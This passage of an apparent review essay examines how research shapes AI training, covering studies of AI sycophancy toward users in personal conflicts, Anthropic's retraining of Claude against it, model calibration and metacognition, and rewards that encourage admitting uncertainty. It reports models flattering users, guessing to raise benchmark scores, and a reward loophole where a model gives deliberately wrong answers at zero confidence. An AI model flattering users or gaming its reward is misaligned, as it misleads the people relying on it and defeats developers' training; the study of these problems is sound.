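In the rest of the *Science* study, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to test whether approval from an AI changes how someone handles a conflict.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts. In one post, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Reddit's readers had blamed the person who wrote each post, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either approved of their actions in the post or blamed them, then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o in an eight-round chat.

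| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, after approval compared with blame | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict; reply warm or machine-like | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict; reply presented as from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict; live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm or whether participants believed an AI had written it. Those who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a reply that blamed them, compared with 50% after one that approved.

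The main weakness is that no group in the live chat received balanced advice or no advice at all. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from approval making people more stubborn and how much from blame making them more apologetic. The participants also reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. The live chat was the most realistic experiment and produced the smallest effects.

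The participants' ratings of the AI may matter more to a developer. In the live chat, people who received approval rated the quality of the responses 9% higher than people who received blame, and they were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. If a company rewards its model for such ratings, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up feedback in April 2025, it will probably make the model more approving. This experimental result concerns the reward itself, so it could directly inform a training decision, such as giving user ratings less weight.

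The Decoder quotes no reply from the companies whose models the study covered. It reports a claim by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, that sycophantic behaviour resulted from deliberate reinforcement learning after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. If he is right, users' reactions had already affected training, but by making a model more flattering.

### Sycophancy in Claude's conversations

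Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) came out five weeks after the *Science* paper. Its researchers took a random sample of 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier then identified roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. About three-quarters of these concerned health, careers, relationships or money.

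Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the conversations for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In a typical failure, Claude agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In another, it helped someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

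These percentages can't be compared with the much higher ones in the *Science* study. Anthropic graded real conversations by its own standard and counted all of them, while Cheng and colleagues excluded answers that took no clear position. Anthropic also didn't compare Claude with human advisers, so its study doesn't show whether a friend would have done better.

Anthropic focused on relationships because they produced the most sycophantic conversations, even though the rate of sycophancy was higher for spirituality. With 12% of all requests for guidance and a sycophancy rate of 25%, relationships accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations. This choice makes sense if the aim is to help the most users, but it requires data on how often people raise each subject, which an outside researcher testing a model on a fixed set of prompts doesn't have.

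Anthropic then looked for the cause and found that users pushed back on Claude's response in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic suggests that pushback makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral because Claude is trained to be helpful and empathetic and gets only one side of the story.

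Pushback can't explain much of the problem with relationships, though. If it raises the rate of sycophancy from 9% to 18%, six more conversations with pushback in every hundred would add only about half a percentage point, while the rate for relationships was 16 points above the overall average. Pushback might increase sycophancy more in conversations about relationships than in others, or one-sided accounts might cause most of it without any pushback. The 18% may also partly reflect how Anthropic defined sycophancy. One criterion was whether Claude kept its position when challenged, a test it can fail only if someone challenges it.

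### From pushback to training data

Anthropic used the results to create new training data for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff first identified how users pushed back before Claude gave in, such as by criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. They used these patterns to build synthetic scenarios in which someone asks for relationship advice. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution.

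The post doesn't explain how the grades changed the model. They could have been used as rewards in reinforcement learning or to mark the better response in each pair. Either way, no person had to judge each response, so the method avoids the preference for approval that Cheng and colleagues found in their participants. But it depends on whether the grader can recognise sycophancy. If Claude tends to accept a user's framing, a second instance of Claude might not notice the first one doing so.

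Anthropic measured the result with what it calls a stress test. It collected conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier versions of Claude had responded sycophantically to people seeking personal guidance. It gave the new model part of each conversation, presenting the earlier responses as the model's own, and graded what it wrote next. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so changing course is harder in this test than in a new chat.

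On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Both new models also did better across all areas of personal guidance, although the synthetic scenarios dealt only with relationships. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Opus 4.7 was questioning the user's framing, which Cheng and colleagues had been unable to train Llama 3 8B to do, but a few chosen examples don't show how often this happens.

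Training on relationship scenarios may have taught the model to resist pressure in general, which would explain the improvement in other areas and make this kind of data useful beyond relationship advice. The new models may also have improved for unrelated reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that many things change between model generations, and that it can't say how much the new data contributed without a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the synthetic scenarios.

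The selection of conversations could also exaggerate the difference, because they all come from cases in which an earlier Claude failed. If many of those failures were by Opus 4.6, the test concentrates on that model's weaknesses, and a new model with different weaknesses would do better even if it were just as sycophantic overall. A new random sample of conversations with Opus 4.7, graded in the same way as the original 38,000, would be a fairer comparison. Anthropic's staff checked a small number of the grades by hand, but a Claude model did nearly all of the grading.

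### Where the two studies fall on the scale

Anthropic's study reaches the third step on the scale of evidence. The company says its research "shaped the training" of two named models, and it describes the data it made and how it graded the responses. OpenAI disclosed less about the sycophancy reward in GPT-5. Anthropic's study doesn't reach the fourth step, because comparing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 doesn't isolate the effect of the new data.

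The final percentages probably weren't available when Anthropic's staff designed the scenarios, because the sample includes conversations from April 2026 and Anthropic had already trained and tested both models by the end of that month. The staff may have worked from earlier results or from part of the sample, but the post doesn't give the order of events.

There is much less evidence that the academic work influenced Claude. The *Science* paper appeared too late to have much effect on models Anthropic finished by April, but the preprint was public in October 2025 and the first version of *ELEPHANT* (2025) in May of that year. Both tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, among other models, and both dealt heavily with personal conflicts. Anthropic's staff could easily have read them. However, the post names no academic study of sycophancy and doesn't use the terms "social sycophancy" or "face". It describes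 sycophancy as something Anthropic already measured. The link from Cheng and colleagues to Opus 4.7 therefore rests on a shared topic and the order of events, which is the first step.

In their controlled experiment with Llama 3 8B, preference training greatly reduced validation in a small model, but no developer has said that it used their training pairs in a product. Anthropic changed a product, but it has no controlled comparison to isolate the effect of its data. It also used a different method and defined sycophancy differently, so the Llama result makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

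Anthropic's study draws less on psychology than the Stanford work does. Its researchers graded records of conversations and ran no controlled experiment. The study counts as a cognitive-science finding only if it is enough to borrow the concept of sycophancy and ask how social pressure changes a model's answers. Under a stricter definition, the retraining would be an example of a company monitoring its product and correcting a fault, and psychological research on that fault would have no documented effect on Claude's training.

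## Whether models know what they know

Sharma and colleagues found that assistants often changed a correct answer when a user questioned it. A model that could tell its reliable answers from its guesses would have had a reason to keep the reliable ones. Psychologists study this ability in people as part of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Researchers have tested the monitoring part in language models since at least 2020. Some were psychologists, but others used methods from statistics and machine learning, so if a developer later trains a model to be less overconfident, it isn't obvious which field deserves credit.

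### Measuring confidence in people

In a typical experiment, a person answers a long series of questions and rates their confidence in each answer. In some versions, before trying each question, they predict whether they will know the answer. The researcher then compares these ratings or predictions with how the person actually did.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, distinguishes two properties of confidence ratings. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, so a well-calibrated person is right on 80% of the answers they rate at 80%. Metacognitive sensitivity is the ability to give higher ratings to right answers than to wrong ones. A student who rates every answer at 70% and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but the ratings don't help find the mistakes.

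Sensitivity is hard to compare between people because it depends on how well they do the task. Someone who knows a subject well has better evidence both for choosing an answer and for noticing a doubtful one. Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory, which treats each answer as a decision based on noisy evidence. In this theory, d′ measures how well a person tells the alternatives apart, and meta-d′ measures how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that meta-d′ is in the same units as d′. If a person has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5, so their confidence reflects only part of the evidence behind their answers.

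### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to ask it for a percentage, as one would ask a person. These percentages are mostly too high, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

Researchers can also use token probabilities, which a model calculates for every possible next token before it produces one. If a question has options A to D, the probabilities of the four letters show how strongly the model favours its choice. Psychologists have no equivalent for people, who can't report such numbers directly.

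The remaining method is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. If a model names the same city in 19 of 20 attempts, its answer is probably better grounded than if it names ten different cities. The method works less well when a question has many good answers. In one test at Anthropic, larger models wrote a greater variety of correct programs, so variety became a poorer sign of ignorance as the models improved.

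Different ways of measuring a model's confidence can give different results. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which chat models' stated percentages were better calibrated than their token probabilities, and another study that found systematic overconfidence in stated percentages. A claim that a model is overconfident therefore needs to specify how researchers measured its confidence.

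### Scoring confidence

Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarises the gap between confidence and accuracy. The researcher sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group, and takes an average weighted by the size of the group:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are right. There is only one group, so the ECE is |0.9 − 0.7| = 0.2.

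The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the result:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

Each answer contributes (p − c)², where p is the model's confidence and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the example, the 7 right answers contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each, and the 3 wrong ones contribute (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 each. The model's score is the average, (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25, the same as it would get by giving 50% confidence every time. Lower is better for both scores.

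Neither score measures sensitivity by itself. For that, machine-learning researchers generally use the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The table compares three sets of ratings for the same ten answers:

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
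|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 80% for the seven right answers, 40% for the three wrong ones | 0.26 | 0.076 | 1 |

The last set has the worst ECE, but it is the only one that would help a user decide which answers to check. Training a model only to lower its ECE could produce the second set, in which the model expresses the same doubt about every answer.

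Sensitivity also determines how much accuracy a model can gain by declining to answer some questions. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measured this gain when models answered only the half of the questions on which they were most confident. Models whose confidence carried more information about their own errors tended to gain more (a rank correlation of 0.80), though their final accuracy depended mainly on how good they already were at the task.

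### Anthropic's experiments in 2022

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Most experiments used pretrained models that had not yet been trained as assistants, and all the models tested are now old.

On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models had well-calibrated token probabilities. Calibration improved with model size and with the number of example questions in the prompt. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

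They then had each model answer a question and label its own answer, shown to it as a "proposed answer", true or false. Without examples in the prompt, the probability it gave to "true" was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. But the models had no explicit way to tell that an answer was their own, so this may have tested their ability to check answers more than their knowledge of themselves.

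For a more direct test, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would know the answer. They had each model answer every trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUC of 0.864. The AUC was only 0.606 when the task was filling in the last word of a story, which this training had not included. Training on stories, arithmetic and code as well as trivia raised the story task's AUC to 0.853.

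The predictions also changed with new information. The model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and a 78% chance when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the one in Idaho.

A model could predict well which questions it will answer correctly just by recognising which ones are hard for everyone. To test this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text, and looked at the questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A gave itself an average 46% chance of being right on the questions that only it got right, and 41% on those that only model B got right. Model B gave itself 48% on the questions that only it got right, and 41% on those that only model A got right. The predictions therefore contained a little information specific to each model.

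The research was meant to prepare for training more honest models, and teaching a model to predict its own success was already a small step toward that. However, the paper reports an experiment and doesn't describe a change to a product.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the calibration of two versions of the same model on part of MMLU. The pretrained version was "highly calibrated", meaning that its confidence closely matched its accuracy. After post-training, the match was much weaker. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, so post-training had not made GPT-4 less knowledgeable.

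This result is directly about training, but OpenAI presents it as a limitation and doesn't describe a remedy. Kadavath and colleagues had already seen something similar in models trained with human feedback, which they attributed to reinforcement learning's tendency to concentrate a model's probabilities on whatever earns the most reward. Raising the temperature, a setting that spreads the probabilities more evenly, largely corrected the calibration on three tests. In those models, then, much of the information about uncertainty remained, but in an exaggerated form.

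Post-training doesn't always have this effect. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one Mistral model. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through direct preference optimization. The paper attributes the difference to the loss used in training. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use a proper loss, which a model can minimise only by giving each outcome its true probability, but preference optimization does not. The Brier score is also proper, which is why someone who must give every answer in the example above the same rating does best with 70%.

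The results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models conflict. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the post-trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUC than the pretrained ones at every size tested. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning damaged the models' calibration, and reports that supervised fine-tuning restored it in a small one, with an ECE of 0.034. Part of the disagreement may come from changes in accuracy. If a model always states 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, its ECE halves even though it is no better at telling which of its answers are right. This wouldn't explain the higher AUC, though, so some kinds of post-training probably improve a model's judgement of its answers.

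*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) blames poor calibration on what developers choose to measure. Most benchmarks count only correct answers, so when a change raises accuracy but worsens calibration, developers may not notice. This is a version of the view that a finding must become an evaluation before it changes training. OpenAI knew about the loss of calibration in GPT-4 when it released the model, but developers can easily leave a known fault alone when the usual benchmarks don't measure it.

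### What readers think a model knows

People who use an assistant normally see only its words. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* whether those words convey how likely the model is to be right. Most of the researchers worked in the cognitive sciences department at the University of California, Irvine.

The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States. Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers measured the models' own confidence from token probabilities, which the participants could not see.

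The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

The study's design explains part of the overestimate. To cover the full range of confidence, the researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right. OpenAI reports 70% for GPT-3.5 on MMLU as a whole, although with example questions in the prompt. A participant who expected the model's usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident. The low AUC is better evidence of a communication problem because it depends on how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones rather than on their general opinion of the model.

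In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants trusted answers less when the explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am somewhat sure", so they understood expressions of doubt. They also trusted long explanations (typically 115 words for GPT-3.5) more than short ones (typically 34). The extra text did not help them identify errors. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence, a difference too small to be meaningful.

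The researchers then kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, to simulate an assistant that expresses doubt when its token probabilities are low. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because most of them didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

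This finding suggests a specific change to training. If human judges prefer long explanations, a preference model will learn to reward them, and the assistant will become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues propose this as one possible cause of the gap but didn't test it. Their remedy changed the prompts, not the models' weights.

### More recent models

Moran and Whiting, of the company Pareto AI, tested 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model to predict, yes or no, whether it could answer a question, and compared its predictions with its actual performance. The questions came from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

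The models largely agreed on which factual questions were hard. They differed mainly in how readily they claimed they could answer, and Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. After the researchers adjusted for the models' overall accuracy, knowing that one model claimed it could answer a question and another claimed it could not barely helped predict which would do better. Claude's self-assessments predicted Gemini's performance about as well as they predicted Claude's. The relation between confidence and performance also collapsed when the researchers removed the questions on which all the models agreed.

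Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but only because some models tried to solve the problem before saying whether they could. Trying first is sensible, but it doesn't show that a model knew in advance whether it could solve the problem.

The study supports a doubt that Kadavath and colleagues raised about their own results, that a model may be judging the question rather than itself. However, Moran and Whiting did not train their models to predict success, and they accepted only yes-or-no answers. That format can't distinguish a model that is 60% sure from one that is 95% sure, so it may miss weak self-knowledge. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple statistical model predicted success better than the language model's own answer did, using surface features of the text in which the language model reasoned about its confidence. That text apparently contained useful signs of doubt that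 the language models didn't use when they answered.

### Where the methods came from

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 to check weather forecasts that gave probabilities. Machine-learning researchers began using ECE in the 2010s to test whether programs that classified images and other data were overconfident. Even signal detection theory came to psychology from engineers who worked on radar.

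By the 1970s, psychologists were studying calibration by asking people general-knowledge questions and comparing their confidence with their accuracy. They often found overconfidence. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) cites a well-known review of this work, *Calibration of probabilities*, alongside papers on machine learning, but the citation doesn't show that the psychological research led to the experiments on models.

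The early work on language models came mainly from machine learning. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated when they answered questions, and tried to correct this partly with further training. Nearly all the earlier research that Kadavath and colleagues discuss is of this kind. They say that perhaps the most similar work to their own is a 2020 paper that applied metacognition to chatbots, so the psychological idea had some presence. But a statistician who had never read any psychology could understand their measures, most of their questions, and OpenAI's calibration chart for GPT-4.

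Psychology's contribution is clearer in later work. Psychologists developed ways to measure self-monitoring separately from ability at the task, such as meta-d′, and several papers from 2026 apply them to models. *Rescaling confidence* (2026), for example, uses meta-d′ to study how the choice of rating scale affects a model's reported confidence. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues are psychological in a more basic sense, because they tested how people interpret doubt.

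This history affects which changes in training can be traced to psychology. If a developer rewards a model for well-calibrated confidence and cites the GPT-4 result, that finding has changed training, but there is no documented influence from psychology. A developer that adopted meta-d′ as a training measure, or trained a model to give shorter explanations because long ones lead people to trust it more than they should, would be acting on psychological research. Use of the word "metacognition" is weaker evidence of psychology's influence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses the word for a training method and cites a standard psychological guide to measuring metacognition, but engineers could have arrived at a reward for accurate confidence from the Brier score alone.

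## Training models to admit uncertainty

OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training had made GPT-4's confidence a less reliable indicator of its accuracy, but did not describe a remedy. Researchers have since designed rewards that encourage models to admit doubt, and have tested them on fairly small open models. OpenAI has also described using a related reward to train a commercial model. These rewards draw more on statistics and exam marking than on psychology, though some of the researchers describe their work in psychological terms.

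### Why models guess

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models start making false statements in pretraining, even if the training text contains no mistakes. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper shows that a well-calibrated pretrained model will get at least as many of these facts wrong as appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.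 It could avoid these errors by declining to answer, but pretraining teaches it to imitate the text, which mostly states birthdays with confidence.

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues think the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while abstaining has none. Abstaining therefore never gives the best expected score, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues found this kind of grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions might still place "I don't know" below a fair response that contains hallucinations.

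OpenAI accepts in its announcement of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. It argues that developers use evaluation scores to choose data and training methods, and so tend to keep methods that encourage guessing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their paper that *Nature* published. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers to a question agreed, and abstained if they didn't. With this change, all four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer that compared only accuracy would have rejected it. The experiment shows that this incentive exists, but not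 that any developer has acted on it.

### The threshold rule

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how its answers will be scored. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose the model's chance of being right is p. If it answers, its expected score is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

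Since 1 − t is positive, the expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. Abstaining scores zero, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty as 2, which doesn't fit its formula. The *Nature* version gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. In ordinary grading, t = 0 and a wrong guess loses no points.

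The *Nature* version describes an equivalent rule that may be easier to follow. A correct answer earns one point, an error earns none, and abstaining earns t points. If t is 0.75, a model should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, once used in the American SAT and also in several Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, and that established benchmarks should adopt the rule because developers pay less attention to specialised tests of hallucination. Stating the penalty makes comparisons between models fairer, because otherwise the ranking of a cautious model and a bold one depends on a penalty that neither was told about.

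The rule assumes the model has a usable estimate of its own chance of being right. Moran and Whiting's results suggest that models mostly judge how hard a question is for models in general. Even that judgment would help, since the hardest questions are usually the ones a model should decline.

The main benchmarks did not change quickly. In April 2026, seven months after the first version, Kalai and colleagues still described right-or-wrong grading as the norm on most leaderboards. They mention one recent exception, a "net score" that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. This matches their rule with t = 0.5, but they say testers could add the penalty to the prompt, which suggests that the original prompt omits it. Individual benchmarks may have changed their scoring since then.

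### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers choose their own training rewards, so they don't need to wait for benchmarks to change. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models commonly gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which favours guessing for the same reason that benchmarks do.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

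reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 80% confidence scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. A wrong answer scores −0.64 at 80% confidence, but only −0.01 at 10%.

Damani and colleagues prove that this reward is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right and states its actual chance of being right as its confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right, stating p as the confidence gives the highest expected reward, p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so answers more likely to be right earn more on average. A deliberately absurd answer given with 0% confidence carries no penalty, but it also earns no reward.

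The proof depends on how much weight the reward gives the penalty. If a developer doubled the penalty, an answer with a 20% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.2 − 2 × 0.16 = −0.12. The model would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose and state zero confidence in it, which would earn 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that any weight above 1 creates this loophole, and report that models can learn to exploit badly designed rewards on practical datasets.

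Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then compared the result with the same model trained only for correctness:

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | AUC on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six other datasets |
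|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. AUC also rose from chance to 0.69, so the model wasn't just stating the same moderate confidence every time. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar datasets, where the average error was still 0.21. Training for correctness alone made calibration on those datasets slightly worse than before any reinforcement learning.

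This controlled comparison reaches the fourth step on the scale of evidence, though only for a small research model.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), most of them at ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, tested the threshold rule itself as a reward in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct mathematics problems, told it a randomly chosen threshold t for each one, and scored its answers with Kalai and colleagues' formula. In preliminary tests the model refused more often, but the threshold had little effect on when it did so, and it declined too many questions even when errors carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues think the random thresholds made the training signal too noisy. The penalty for an error did vary widely, from almost nothing when t was near 0 to 99 points when t was 0.99.

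They had more success when the model stated its confidence and a separate rule withheld any answer below the threshold. They derived the reward for this by averaging a rescaled version of the threshold rule over all possible thresholds. If every threshold is equally likely, the result is 2qc − q², which is equivalent to the reward Damani and colleagues reached from an argument about calibration rather than exam marking.

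Wu and colleagues measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when a model could withhold some of its answers. On hard mathematics problems, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. Each gain is relative to the model's own results when it answers everything, so the smaller model did not necessarily make fewer mistakes than GPT-5. On SimpleQA, which was unlike anything in this training, the small model's calibration error was about the same as those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it knew far fewer of the answers. A model's ability to judge what it knows is evidently somewhat separate from how much it knows, and developers can train that ability directly.

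A new training method may overcome the failure of stated thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports teaching a model to adjust its decisions to a threshold in the prompt, without a separate rule for withholding answers.

### Accurate confidence and faithful confidence

A model's stated confidence can fail to match how often the model is right. It can also fail to match the model's internal confidence, which researchers usually judge by how consistent its repeated answers are. A model that gives the same wrong answer in 19 of 20 attempts and says it is 95% sure reports its internal confidence faithfully but misleads the reader. If it said it was 50% sure, its caution would be useful to the reader but wouldn't reflect how consistently it gives that answer.

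Damani and colleagues rewarded accurate confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, by researchers at Yale University and Google Research, aims mainly at faithfulness. In their method, the model writes several responses to a question and gives a confidence score for each sentence. The main reward depends on how closely these scores match its internal confidence, and smaller rewards cover correctness, calibration and format. The model also predicts how faithful its own scores are, and the researchers compare this prediction with the measured result:

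Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − measured faithfulness)²

Training then multiplies the faithfulness advantage of responses with above-average faithfulness by 1 + Z. If the model predicted 0.9 and the true figure was 0.5, Z is 0.84 and the multiplier is 1.84. A perfect prediction doubles the advantage. The model therefore learns most from responses that were faithful and that it judged correctly. This is closer than a plain Brier penalty to what psychologists mean by metacognition, because the model has to assess its own assessment.

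The researchers trained three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and one Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, on 2,000 trivia questions each. They then scored how faithfully the models expressed uncertainty on ten datasets, with 1 as a perfect score. Llama's average rose from 0.60 to 0.84, and the largest Qwen3 model's rose from 0.54 to 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with prompts designed to help them express uncertainty faithfully.

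The self-assessment's contribution is less clear. Without it, Llama still reached 0.77 with the same training, so most of its improvement came from the other rewards. The largest Qwen3 model fell slightly to 0.51 without it, so all of that model's improvement came from the self-assessment. Llama's internal confidence predicted its accuracy less well with the self-assessment (a Brier score of 0.26) than without it (0.20), though both scores were better than the 0.33 it started with. The researchers caution that getting better at this kind of prediction is not the same as broad metacognitive awareness.

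Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs accurate confidence more than faithful confidence. But developers can measure faithfulness by repeating a question, even when nobody knows the right answer.

### Learning to compare lines of reasoning

Training a model to refuse can make it refuse too much. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), mainly at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Tencent, tried a less direct approach in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*. They showed models two solutions to the same mathematics problem and trained the models to explain which was more trustworthy. A much larger model supplied the judgements. Some pairs set a correct solution by a small model against an incorrect one by a larger model, so that the model being trained couldn't simply favour the more sophisticated style. After about 70,000 of these comparisons, the models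 went through ordinary mathematics training, which usually included reinforcement learning.

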